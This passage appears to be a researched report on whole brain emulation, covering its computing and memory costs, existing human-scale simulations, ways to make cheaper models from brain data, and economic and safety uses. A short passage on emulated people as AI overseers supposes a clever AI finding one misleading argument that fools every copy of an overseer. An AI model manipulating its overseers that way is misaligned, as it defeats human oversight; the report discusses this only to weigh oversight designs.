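An hour of a human emulation would therefore cost between $20,000 and $240,000, with a central estimate of about $50,000–70,000. Running one continuously for a year on 20,000 chips at the contract price would cost about $410 million. The on-demand figures are somewhat theoretical, because few providers could supply 20,000 connected chips at short notice. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of chip in early 2026.

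### The largest simulations so far

Several teams have simulated networks with about as many neurons as a human brain, all using point neurons. The first two rows of the table come from *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which surveys earlier work.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Time step | Computing time per second of brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's Compass, based on macaque wiring | 65 billion | 16 trillion | 1 ms | 388 s |
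| Human-scale cerebellum on Japan's K computer | 68 billion | not given | 0.1 ms | 416 s |
| Fudan University's Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 1 ms | 65–119 s |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | not given | not given |

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes the Fudan run, which used 14,012 graphics chips (GPUs) with 16 gigabytes of memory each. The simulation ran at 1/65 of real time when neurons fired seven times a second, and at 1/120, the figure people often quote, when they fired 30 times a second. The main bottlenecks were memory access and communication. The team roughly halved the heaviest traffic between chips by choosing which neurons to put on each one.

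The run was much less demanding than the detailed case above because its time steps were ten times as long, it had less than a third of the synapses, and it left out learning and the delays between neurons. With one-millisecond steps, voltages were about 5% off after one second, and the errors tended to grow in longer runs. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) argues that no published GPU software for point neurons yet scales to a whole cluster while meeting neuroscientists' accuracy requirements.

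*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) reports a run with twice as many synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The run used 18,432 nodes, each with two processors. The main computation took about 2,900 seconds, but the paper doesn't state how much brain activity it covered, so we can't compare its speed with a brain's.

The simulation sustained 24.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about 1% of the theoretical peak of the nodes it used. This is strong evidence that arithmetic doesn't limit such models. The whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory. Those nodes have about 2.7 petabytes of memory in total, or 27 bytes per synapse, close to the estimates in the memory table.

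Communication was the other difficulty, because the average message between processes was 357 bytes and the network needs packets of several thousand bytes to work efficiently. CerebroSim therefore bundles messages that are going the same way. Because a spike takes time to have its effect, CerebroSim can also send messages that aren't yet due while the processors do other work. Together these changes improved overall performance by 59–262% compared with a standard method.

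Feng and colleagues also found a way to cut memory use by 78%, but it would not work for a real emulation. CerebroSim draws its synapses at random and never changes them, so the program can regenerate each one from a short seed when a spike arrives instead of storing it. A scanned brain's connections can't be regenerated from a seed because they reflect what happened to one person. Even in a random network, the method would fail as soon as learning began to change the synapses.

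### What these runs don't show

The two 86-billion-neuron models take their large-scale wiring from MRI scans and use no measured human connectome. The scans show roughly how strongly small regions connect but can't show individual synapses. In the Fudan model, each region is a cube three millimetres wide, and a cube of cortex contains about 800,000 simulated neurons. Software connected the neurons at random, with probabilities estimated from the scans. The scans were of the project's leader, Jianfeng Feng, but random wiring can't contain his memories, skills or knowledge of language.

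Lu and colleagues compared their model with Feng's brain. When Feng was at rest, the model's predicted fMRI signals had an average correlation of 0.93 with the real ones, but only after the team had tuned its synapses to match those same signals. For a visual task, they estimated the input to the visual cortex from Feng's scans and let activity spread from there. The correlation between predicted and real signals then averaged 0.53 across the brain. They also used the simulated activity to predict how pleasant Feng found 30 pictures, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with Feng's ratings.

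These results probably depend little on the model's size. Lu and colleagues fitted a version with 200 million neurons and report that larger networks with the same statistics produce highly consistent signals. If a network with 1/430 as many neurons as the full model gives nearly the same fMRI signal, matching that signal does not show whether the full model's 86 billion neurons behave like a brain's neurons.

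The runs show that existing supercomputers can hold a simple network of human size and pass spikes between its neurons. They are weaker evidence that the machines could do the same with detailed neurons. The largest detailed run that Feng and colleagues cite simulated a mouse's cortex, with nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on 145,728 nodes of Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. A human brain has about ten thousand times as many neurons.

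### Why an emulation couldn't run much faster than a person

Adding chips lets a computer simulate a bigger brain, but it helps less in making the brain think faster, because each time step depends on the one before and the chips must compute them in order. They have 100 microseconds to compute each 0.1-millisecond step at human speed, and 100/N microseconds at N times human speed.

With 20,000 chips, each chip holds 4.3 million neurons. At 345 operations per neuron, updating them takes 1.5 billion operations, or about 11 microseconds at half precision. At five times human speed, each time step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 microseconds for handling synapses and exchanging spikes. At ten times human speed, updating the neurons would take longer than the 10-microsecond step.

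Builders could spread the neurons over more chips, but then more spikes would have to travel between chips. A message takes 1.07 microseconds to cross one link in LineShine's network. At 100 times human speed, a step would last one microsecond, so a spike that had to arrive by the next step would be late even if the arithmetic took no time. When Feng and colleagues doubled the nodes for a half-brain model from 9,216 to 18,432, CerebroSim's scaling efficiency fell from 93% to 71% because the processors could no longer overlap communication with other work.

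The limit is less strict than this arithmetic suggests, because many spikes don't have to arrive by the next step. Messages in CerebroSim had 76 steps to arrive on average, though some had only one. If builders kept closely connected neurons on the same chip, most messages between chips might have time to spare. A few times human speed is therefore a fair estimate for a cluster just big enough to hold the brain, but not a strict limit. Existing human-scale simulations with published speeds are at least 65 times slower than a brain, even with much simpler neurons.

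### Simpler neurons and special hardware

If point neurons were good enough, an emulation would need far less arithmetic. Updating 86 billion of them takes 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Each neuron can keep one running total for all incoming pulses with the same time course, so a spike requires only one addition at each synapse it reaches. These additions take another 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s in total. About 55 H100s could do all of this arithmetic. But even if the simulator stored only a strength and a target for each synapse, in six bytes, the synapses would take up a petabyte, which is the memory of nearly 13,000 H100s. Simpler neurons would therefore reduce the number of chips much less than they reduce the arithmetic, unless the emulation could also do without most of its synapses.

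Different hardware could help more, because AI chips are poorly suited to emulation. They combine a lot of arithmetic capacity with a small amount of very fast, expensive memory, whereas an emulation needs a lot of memory and relatively little arithmetic. Each LineShine node has 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory as well as 64 gigabytes of the fast kind. Ordinary memory may be fast enough for synapses that the simulator reads about once a second, although CerebroSim ran faster when Feng and colleagues moved its synapses to the fast memory.

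Neuromorphic chips put memory next to many small processors and do work only when spikes arrive. The largest system that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Intel's Hala Point, holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take about 75 of these machines to hold a human brain's neurons and about 1,300 to hold its synapses. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons are also hard to run on these chips because they need constant updates. Senk (2026) describes neuromorphic engineers competing to run a standard model of the cortex under one square millimetre of brain surface. The model is a useful benchmark but covers a very small part of a human brain.

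The cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, may be easier to speed up than the rest of the brain because its wiring is unusually regular. *Digital Twin Brain* cites a 2019 simulation of a cat-sized cerebellum with a billion neurons that ran slightly faster than real time on a supercomputer with 1,280 processors.

If human emulation became a commercial prospect, someone would probably design chips for it. Such chips could plausibly cut the cost by a factor of ten or more and raise the maximum speed of an emulation. But designing them before researchers know which details matter would be a bad investment, since a chip built for point neurons would be of little use if an emulation turned out to need neurons modeled as multiple compartments.

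### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. The ordinary arithmetic units of 15 H100s could supply that. The detailed emulation, updated at every step, needs about 14,000 times as much.

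Carlsmith's main method starts with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and neurons that fire 0.1 to 1 times a second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes reach synapses every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations for each, which gives

10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

This budget also includes 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires. Carlsmith thinks learning and slower chemical signals probably fit within the same range.

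The estimates differ partly because Carlsmith counts spikes, while the 1.4 × 10^19 figure is based on counting time steps. The event-driven emulation is also based on counting spikes, and its 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s is only three times the top of Carlsmith's range. Nearly all of the remaining difference comes from the neurons. Five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments take 3.45 million FLOP/s, but Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider even one more than necessary.

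The larger difference is that Carlsmith asked how much computing would be enough to do what a brain does by any method, while an emulation has to copy the brain itself, including any parts that turn out to be unnecessary. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a summary of the work, compares Carlsmith's approach to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by looking at an existing one. If the existing bridge contains 100,000 bricks, that many must be enough, but a better design might use fewer.

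Carlsmith's estimate is very uncertain. Scaling up artificial networks that predict the retina's output gives an estimate of 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and scaling up one very detailed network model of a single neuron gives about 10^21. Carlsmith gives these results little weight and considers it less than 10% likely, though possible, that the task requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's estimate also leaves out memory and communication, the two things most likely to limit an emulation, so it doesn't mean that 15 chips could run a copy of a brain.

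It also assumes that the right software exists. A machine-learning developer has to find that software by training, which takes far more computing than running the result. Someone with a perfect brain scan and accurate rules for how neurons behave would already have working software, but would need a far larger computer to run it.

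## Making a cheaper model from an emulation or from brain data

An emulation that costs tens of thousands of dollars an hour would be too expensive for most work. Its builders could try to shrink it by simplifying its parts or by training a smaller network to imitate it. They could also skip the emulation and look for something in brain data that improves ordinary machine learning.

### The brain's 20 watts

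An emulation running on 20,000 H100 chips, each drawing its rated 700 watts, would use 14 megawatts before cooling. That is 700,000 times the roughly 20 watts that a human brain uses.

A computer has to calculate what a brain does physically. When two inputs reach a dendrite, their currents add up because the charge flows into the same piece of cell. A simulator must fetch the numbers that represent those currents, add them, update the voltage and the ion channels, and repeat this 10,000 times per simulated second. Each extra biological detail adds operations, even if that detail has nothing to do with thinking.

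The brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence at that power. Even 15 H100s, enough to match Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, would draw about 10 kilowatts. Getting close to 20 watts would take either hardware that works more like neurons or a program that reaches the same results with much less arithmetic.

### Replacing neurons with learned approximations

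One way to reduce the arithmetic is to train a small network to do what a detailed neuron model does. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) describes the best-known attempt, which started from a compartment model of a large pyramidal neuron in rat cortex. The researchers fed the model random input spikes for more than 200 hours of simulated time, then trained artificial networks to predict the cell's voltage and whether it fired at each millisecond.

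A network with seven layers of 128 channels each, given the previous 153 milliseconds of input, did this well. Given one random millisecond with a spike and one without, it scored the one with the spike higher 99.1% of the time. Other networks that met the researchers' standard had five to eight layers. Most of this depth was needed because of NMDA receptors, whose current depends on the local voltage, so that neighbouring synapses can amplify one another. A single hidden layer was enough without these receptors, and a single hidden unit was enough for a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron.

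Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, matched the same cell to the same standard with 53,000 parameters, compared with about 10 million for the seven-layer network. Their model keeps a set of slowly fading memory values, as a real cell does. A version that first sums neighbouring synapses into branches needed 8,000 parameters. The seven-layer result therefore doesn't mean that one neuron is inherently as complex as a deep network.

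The table estimates how much computation such networks would need in a human brain emulation, assuming two operations per parameter every millisecond. It leaves out the computation needed to simulate the synapses.

| Neuron model | Parameters | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five compartments | – | 3.5 million | 3.0 × 10^17 |
| 100 compartments | – | 69 million | 6 × 10^18 |
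| Seven-layer network | 10 million | 20 billion | 1.7 × 10^21 |
| Leaky memory neuron | 53,000 | 106 million | 9 × 10^18 |
| Leaky memory neuron with branches | 8,000 | 16 million | 1.4 × 10^18 |

By this count, even the smallest network takes about five times as much arithmetic as a five-compartment neuron. It would save arithmetic only if an emulation needed neurons with dozens or hundreds of compartments. The count makes the networks look a little slower than they are, because they consist mostly of dense multiplications, which AI chips do much faster than other arithmetic. That probably helps explain why the seven-layer network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the full simulation, as Beniaguev reports.

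The accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, because a neuron is silent in most milliseconds. A false-alarm rate of 0.2% would add two false spikes a second, which is more than many cortical neurons fire. Some of these would be real spikes predicted a millisecond early or late, which might do little harm, but in a network each neuron's errors become input to other neurons.

Human neurons may be harder to approximate than rat neurons. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, review work that used networks of various depths to approximate models of both. At every depth, the approximation was less accurate for the human neuron.

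The newest approximations can each cover many cells. In *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale*, Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one network for each of three types of human inhibitory neuron. Each network takes a few measurable features of a cell as input, such as its resting voltage, so it doesn't need retraining for every cell. The networks ran up to 3,640 times faster than the original simulator, though the simulator handled only one prediction at a time.

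The networks' voltage errors were 1.7–2.7%, while the simulator differed from recordings of real cells by 13–24%, so for these cells the approximation adds much less error than the biological model already contains. But Ghafourpour and colleagues tested steady injected currents, which are much simpler than input from thousands of synapses. *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology* (2026), which describes a related method, leaves populations of interacting neurons to future work.

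### Pruning synapses

Most of an emulation's memory goes to synapses, so simplifying the neurons would not solve the main hardware problem. To save memory, the builders have to delete synapses. They could remove the weakest ones, run the emulation, compare it with the full version and adjust the remaining synapses to compensate. Engineers prune artificial neural networks in much the same way, often with little loss of accuracy.

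Weak synapses may still matter together. Suppose the weakest half supply 10% of a neuron's input. In the two-neuron circuit from the section on wiring maps, a 10% loss of strength would make activity fade over 53 milliseconds instead of 100. Strengthening the remaining synapses by about 11% would restore the total input, but not whatever information the deleted connections carried. This might not matter for generic skills, but in a copy of a particular person, some of the weak synapses could be memory traces of things that happened only once.

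### Distilling activity or behaviour

Distillation is a more radical approach, in which a new network, the student, learns to reproduce what the emulation does. The student's internal design can be completely different from the emulation's. It can train on the emulation's internal activity or only on its behaviour, which carry vastly different amounts of information.

*Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (2013) counts one bit per neuron per millisecond for a mouse, or 7.5 × 10^10 bits per second. The same count for a human gives 8.6 × 10^13. Most of those bits record that a neuron did not fire. If neurons fire about once a second, each one's spikes carry at most 11 bits per second, or about 10^12 for the whole human brain. The true figure is lower because neurons' activity is correlated.

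Behaviour carries far less information. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), Zheng and Meister surveyed many human activities and found that people typically produce about 10 bits per second. This measures how quickly a person's choices determine the outcome of a task, such as which key they press next. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives a figure of 39 bits per second for speech and reports an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the limit of 10 bits per second applies to deliberate thought, while the unconscious control of movement carries much more.

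How much the student has to learn is also uncertain. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) contrasts a common estimate of 10^14 bits for the brain, based on counting synapses, with Landauer's 1986 estimate of 10^9 bits for what human memory holds in practice. Dividing either estimate by a signal's rate gives the shortest time in which that signal could carry that much information.

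| Signal | Bits per second | Time for 10^9 bits | Time for 10^14 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate behaviour | 10 | 3.2 years | 320,000 years |
| Speech | 39 | 10 months | 81,000 years |
| All spikes | up to 10^12 | a thousandth of a second | 100 seconds |

These are best cases, because no one could learn a person's memories from 100 seconds of spikes when the brain would use very few of those memories in that time. Still, internal activity is clearly the better signal if the student needs to match the emulation closely. Builders could also use it to train a separate student for each brain region on the spikes that enter and leave it, provided the students' errors don't build up when they are connected.

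Behaviour has some advantages as training data that the table leaves out. A student that starts as a language model already captures most of what people have in common, so it has to learn only what is different about this person. Builders could also rerun the emulation from the same state many times, with different random noise, to estimate how likely each response is, which would give the student more information than a single response. But at $50,000–70,000 an hour, 3.2 years of behaviour would cost $1.4–1.9 billion.

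A few seconds of behaviour are much easier to capture than years of changing beliefs. What someone says next depends mostly on their present state and existing memories, and one year of running the emulation provides about six million five-second examples, but only one example of how a year changes a person. A hundred year-long examples would cost about $41 billion at the contract prices in the previous section, and would still cover only a few of the lives the person might have led.

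The student would also need some way to keep learning as the person does, and small errors in that learning would build up. If it took slightly the wrong lesson from an argument in January, it might seek out different people in February than the person would have. Any mistakes in the emulation's learning rules would also pass to the student. Someone who wants only a capable worker can avoid much of this by training the student on the emulation's performance of short tasks and giving it an ordinary machine-learning method for picking up new ones.

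### Imitating a person from an interview

A living person can supply behavioural data just by giving their time, without an emulation. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave a language model each transcript and asked it to answer surveys as that person would.

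On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, the imitations matched the person's actual answer about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers about 81% of the time, so the imitations were about 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. Models given only demographic details, such as age and sex, scored about 71% on the same scale, so much of the accuracy came from general patterns in what similar people think. The interviews helped less with economic games, in which people decide how to share or risk money.

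At 39 bits per second, two hours of uninterrupted speech would carry about 280,000 bits, thousands of times less than even Landauer's estimate of human memory. Such an imitation therefore can't contain most of what a person knows. Survey answers also don't show whether it could do the person's job or how it would change over a year. But it already predicts opinions fairly accurately, and it costs almost nothing compared with a brain scan.

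### Training AI on brain recordings

Interviews may miss the abilities that AI lacks. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that some brain functions shape behavior but are hard to infer from it. If they are right, a model would learn these functions poorly from ordinary training data and might learn them better from recordings of brain activity.

In *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control*, Kapitonova and Ball (2026) report one of the best-controlled tests so far of using brain data in training. They trained networks to reach for targets with a simulated two-joint, six-muscle arm. They also rewarded each network for making its internal activity resemble motor cortex recordings from one of three monkeys that had made similar movements. Once trained, the networks ran without brain data.

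This reduced the typical squared error by 11–73% compared with training on the task alone. Kapitonova and Ball then replaced the brain recordings with other signals, including random ones, recordings matched to the wrong movements, and the monkeys' actual hand movements. The mismatched recordings often made the networks perform worse than no extra signal, so the benefit did not come merely from adding a constraint.

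Hand movements came much closer to matching the brain recordings. Brain recordings gave the lowest error in ten of 18 comparisons, and hand movements did in the other eight. When Kapitonova and Ball pooled the results, the brain recordings did significantly better on two of the three sets of targets. This advantage is modest, given that the recordings require electrodes in a monkey's brain while a camera can record hand movements. The results also come from a simulated arm, which is very different from a general-purpose AI. Both researchers are affiliated with a company, NeuroMentum AI.

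Other teams have used human scans. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) describes brain-tuning, in which researchers adjust a trained speech model to predict a listener's fMRI responses to the audio given to the model. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) extends this to several listeners at once and reports better performance on tasks that depend on meaning.

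In 2019 researchers made an image classifier more robust by training it to match patterns of similarity predicted for mouse visual cortex. Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow point out in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?* (2026) that gains like this may come from generic effects, such as added noise or ignoring fine detail in images. In their mathematical model, even brain data unrelated to the task helps slightly.

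Lewis and colleagues used the model, in which both the brain and the task follow linear equations with random noise, to work out when brain data is worth buying. With a large budget, one should collect some only if

F = (c_T / c_B) × (d_x − d_ℓ)/d_x × σ²/δ > 1

Here c_T is the cost of one ordinary training example and c_B the cost of one brain measurement. The measured brain activity reflects only d_ℓ of the input's d_x dimensions, so the middle term is the share of the input that the brain ignores. The last term compares the noise in the task, σ², with δ, a measure of how hard it is to get useful information from the brain. In the paper's fMRI example, the brain ignores 90% of the input, so if a brain measurement costs 20 times as much as an ordinary example, σ² must be at least 22 times δ.

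In this model, the learner uses brain data to work out what to ignore. It could eventually learn this from ordinary data, so even unlimited brain data is worth only a fixed number of ordinary examples. Brain data would therefore probably do little to improve a frontier language model. At one sample every two seconds, the 14,000 hours of scans planned at Stanford would yield about 25 million samples, while large language models train on trillions of words. Real brains and tasks aren't linear, but the prediction that brain data helps most where other data is scarce seems sensible, and robot control may be one such area.

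Copying the brain's wiring into an AI system's architecture has a similar problem, because most of its apparent benefit disappeared under the fairer controls described in the section on fly models.

### Learning rules and innate drives

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes think the most valuable things to copy from the brain are its learning rules and the circuits that determine its motivations. They think an adult's detailed wiring matters much less, because it mostly results from experience, and a machine can get its own experience.

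The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, so people must inherit a compact set of instructions for growing a brain that can learn. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap that Marblestone co-wrote, estimates that such a list would take up to 10^15 bits. The genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits, which is less than 1/100,000 of that. Some researchers have imitated this compactness by training a small "genome" network to generate the weights of a larger one, which forces the larger network to use simple, general patterns.

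Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex and most of the cerebellum, starts with almost no knowledge. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits that supply rewards and other training signals. Byrnes wants researchers to work out the innate drives behind human social and moral feelings and build edited versions into AI. This would take much less scanning than an emulation, since the steering subsystem is only about 4% of the brain.

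Songbirds show how an innate system can train a learned one. A young bird memorises its tutor's song and then practises. Its dopamine neurons fire more when a note comes out better than expected and less when it comes out worse. The bird learns the tutor's song, but the machinery that turns it into a reward appears to be much older. Human tastes for money or art may work similarly.

Finding these rules will be hard. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* notes that human rewards have many components, which change with age and with how hungry or tired someone is. Most of the genetic diversity among the brain's cell types lies outside the cortex, probably in steering regions, so the circuits there may be small but intricate. Researchers also can't easily infer the brain's goals from its activity. A language model trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted listeners'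 brain responses equally well, so researchers couldn't tell from this comparison which goal, if either, the brain has.

For someone who only wants capable AI, the brain's learning rules look more valuable than its drives, because developers can already choose what to reward. A child learns to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs, so there may be a better learning method to discover. But image classifiers have improved a lot without becoming more brain-like. By 2024, their scores for predicting brain activity on nine standard sets of recordings from visual areas had been flat for about six years.

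Brain research also has a mixed history as a source of ideas for AI. Convolutional networks, which transformed computer vision, took their basic design from studies of visual cortex. But with temporal-difference learning, a method of learning from errors in predicted reward, brain research confirmed a good idea that AI researchers already had. Computer scientists developed the method in the 1980s, and neuroscientists recognised it in dopamine neurons about a decade later.

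## What emulations would offer beyond AI assistants and robots

Buyers would compare a human emulation with the AI systems and robots already on sale. One of the most capable AI systems in late 2026 is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and direct more than a thousand other AI agents, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. It scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, up from 17.9% for the previous version.

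Robots are less useful so far. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台* (2026), and shops, theme parks and other public venues accounted for most of the growth. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025. Zhou puts the number doing work in the low thousands and says customers bought most of the rest for entertainment. But the software that controls robots is improving quickly. On a simulated robotics test, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for the previous version.

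An emulation would be worth building only if it could do something AI assistants and robots can't, or do what they do better or more cheaply. The comparison below optimistically assumes that the emulation learns normally, behaves like the person it copies and runs at about human speed.

### Copies of skilled workers

The economist Robin Hanson has worked out in most detail what copyable people would do to an economy. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he explained that an employer could train one emulation, or "em", for a job and then copy it a million times, so even very long training would cost little per worker. Much of the work would go to spurs, copies that an em would make at the start of the working day and that would retire or end after one task. Hanson estimates that using spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever a spur learned would be lost.

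Wages would then collapse. If a job paid much more than the cost of running an em, someone would make another copy to take it. Hanson expects that once about 1,000 people have been scanned, nearly all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. This assumes that enough ems would agree to copy themselves and that they would not band together to limit competition, according to a passage from the book quoted on Econlib.

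In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson said that most emulations would be copies of the best few hundred humans, and that everyone else would have to retire. Machines very unlike people leave many jobs that people do better. But emulations are so similar to people that if they were much better at one job, they would probably be better at nearly all of them. The economy might double every few weeks, because factories could produce workers as fast as they produce machines.

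A 2016 review on Econlib objected that employers would mostly copy humble workaholics with little private life, so most of Hanson's detailed picture of em society would be wrong. This criticism of his sociology is reasonable, but it doesn't make copied workers less valuable to employers.

A bigger problem is Hanson's assumption that other AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, which leaves a long period of high demand for em labour. AI agents already do many of the jobs Hanson expected ems to do, and companies can copy them just as easily. Hanson also assumed that an em's cost would be roughly proportional to its speed up to about a million times human speed, and that a typical em would run a thousand times faster than a person. The estimates in the section on computing power suggest a few times human speed on existing chips.

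### What the work would cost

If an emulation needed 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, slightly less than the contract price in the section on computing power, it would cost $40,000 an hour. By comparison, a professional who charges $200 an hour would charge $800 for a written analysis that takes four hours.

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes. If it reads 500,000 tokens of background material and writes 100,000, most of them reasoning that the customer never sees, the analysis costs

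0.5 × $8 + 0.1 × $40 = $8

| Who does the analysis | Cost per hour of human-equivalent work | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | $200 | $800 |
| Emulation at human speed | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| Emulation at five times human speed, on the same chips | $8,000 | $32,000 |
| Emulation made a thousand times cheaper, at human speed | $40 | $160 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $2 | $8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, using ten times as many tokens | $20 | $80 |

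At $40,000 an hour, the emulation costs 200 times as much as the professional and 20,000 times as much as the AI. Assuming 2,000 working hours a year, an employer would save money only by copying someone whose work is worth more than $80 million a year. The collapse in wages that Hanson predicts therefore couldn't begin until emulations became much cheaper to run.

A thousandfold reduction would make the emulation five times cheaper than the professional, though still 20 times as expensive as the AI. But the AI's price assumes that it succeeds. Suppose the analysis is hard enough that the AI's work is acceptable only 41.3% of the time, its score on the Remote Labor Index. A professional spends half an hour checking the result, for $100, and redoes the whole analysis when it isn't good enough:

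$8 + $100 + 0.587 × $800 ≈ $580

The cheaper emulation would cost $260 if a professional also checked its work and never had to redo it, so it would be worth buying for tasks that AI often fails. This advantage would shrink as AI improved. If the AI succeeded 90% of the time, its total cost would fall to about $190, or lower if its work needed less careful checking.

### Trusted people as overseers

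Governments and AI companies need people they trust to check what AI systems do, and such people are scarce. With emulation, they could choose someone with a long record of good judgement and run as many copies as they could afford.

Copies could also inspect secrets without being able to disclose them afterwards, which no human inspector can do. Hanson describes a "safe", a sealed computer that takes in copies of a person and lets out a single bit of information. Inside it, a copy of an inspector could examine an AI company's most secret designs, answer yes or no to whether they break a rule, and then end. A company that would never admit an ordinary inspector might accept this. An AI inspector could work the same way, but both sides would need to trust the AI.

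The cost makes emulations impractical for routine oversight of AI output. A person reading 250 words a minute gets through about 20,000 tokens an hour, and generating that many with Fable 5.2 costs $0.80. An hour of an emulation's reading would cost 50,000 times as much as the text it was checking. Even if emulation became a thousand times cheaper, it would still cost 50 times as much. Organisations would have to reserve emulations for a few important decisions, and they could usually hire living experts for those instead.

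Copies of one person also provide less protection than the same number of different people. If a misleading argument fools one copy, it will probably fool them all, so a clever AI would need to find only one such argument. A bad scan or slightly wrong learning rules might also cause an overseer to make errors, and every copy would share them.

### A starting point for superintelligence

A more ambitious plan is to gradually make an emulated person more intelligent, in the hope that the result will keep human values. Anna Salamon presented a related idea in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. Salamon thinks emulation might help people build safe AI, but would not be "a stable resting point", because something more powerful would follow.

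In the most favourable scenario, the emulation improves in small steps. After each step, an unmodified copy questions the new version and can restore the old one if its character has changed. Builders of ordinary AI can save old versions too, but they don't start from a person with a known history of friendships, promises and difficult choices.

This plan requires changes that greatly increase intelligence without altering what the person cares about. Hanson assumes that brains are too complex and poorly understood for anyone to make more than a limited set of useful tweaks to an em. If he is right, the emulation will stay close to human ability. Builders might instead try many random changes and keep those that raise scores on intelligence tests. But this would select for intelligence without protecting the person's values, and there is no equally good test for values. The unmodified copy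 would also become a worse judge as the gap grew, because it couldn't follow the new version's reasoning. Developers of trained AI face the same difficulty when they supervise systems more capable than themselves.

Machine learning could weaken the case further. If builders couldn't measure some parts of the brain and instead trained artificial substitutes to make the emulation perform well, there would be no particular reason to expect the substitutes to preserve the donor's values.

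### A specimen of human values

Researchers could instead leave the emulation unchanged and study how it makes moral judgements. They could save its state, present a dilemma, restore the saved state and present the dilemma again with one detail changed. The emulation would not remember the earlier versions, whereas a living volunteer would, and would try to be consistent. The researchers could also follow the activity of every modelled neuron as the emulation decided. The study would need only a few emulations. At $40,000 an hour, 1,000 ten-minute sessions would cost about $6.7 million.

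However, one person's values don't represent all of humanity's, and emulating each additional person would require destroying another brain. Living people can already answer questions about their values, and language models have learned a great deal about human moral reasoning from text. The AI imitations based on two-hour interviews, described in the previous section, came fairly close to matching people's survey answers.

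An emulation could add the most by showing what a person would come to believe after years of careful thought, which surveys can't measure. But its learning would have to stay accurate for years, which is the hardest thing to get right and to check. Each year of continuous thought would also cost about $350 million. Even a perfect account of human values would not by itself make an AI act on them.

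### A testbed for medicine and neuroscience

Zanichelli and colleagues say the main motives for emulation include basic insight into perception, memory and decision-making, as well as faster testing of neurological and psychiatric treatments. Researchers could give an emulated patient a treatment, then restore the patient's earlier state and simulate the same weeks again without it. Doctors can't do this with a real patient, so in clinical trials they have to compare different people, or the same person at different times.

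Antidepressants usually take several weeks to work. A six-week run of a human emulation would last about 1,000 hours and cost about $40 million. A mouse has less than a seven-hundredth as many synapses as a human, so by the same arithmetic a mouse emulation would cost about $50 an hour, or $50,000 for six weeks. A live mouse is far cheaper to keep, but researchers can't record all its neurons or run the same day of its life twice.

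Testing drugs requires a much more detailed model than the other uses. A drug works by binding to particular molecules, and a network of point neurons doesn't represent molecules. The modellers would have to translate the drug's effects into changes in the model's settings, and if they could do this reliably, they would already know much of what they hoped to learn from the experiment. The model would also miss effects on the liver or heart unless someone added those organs.

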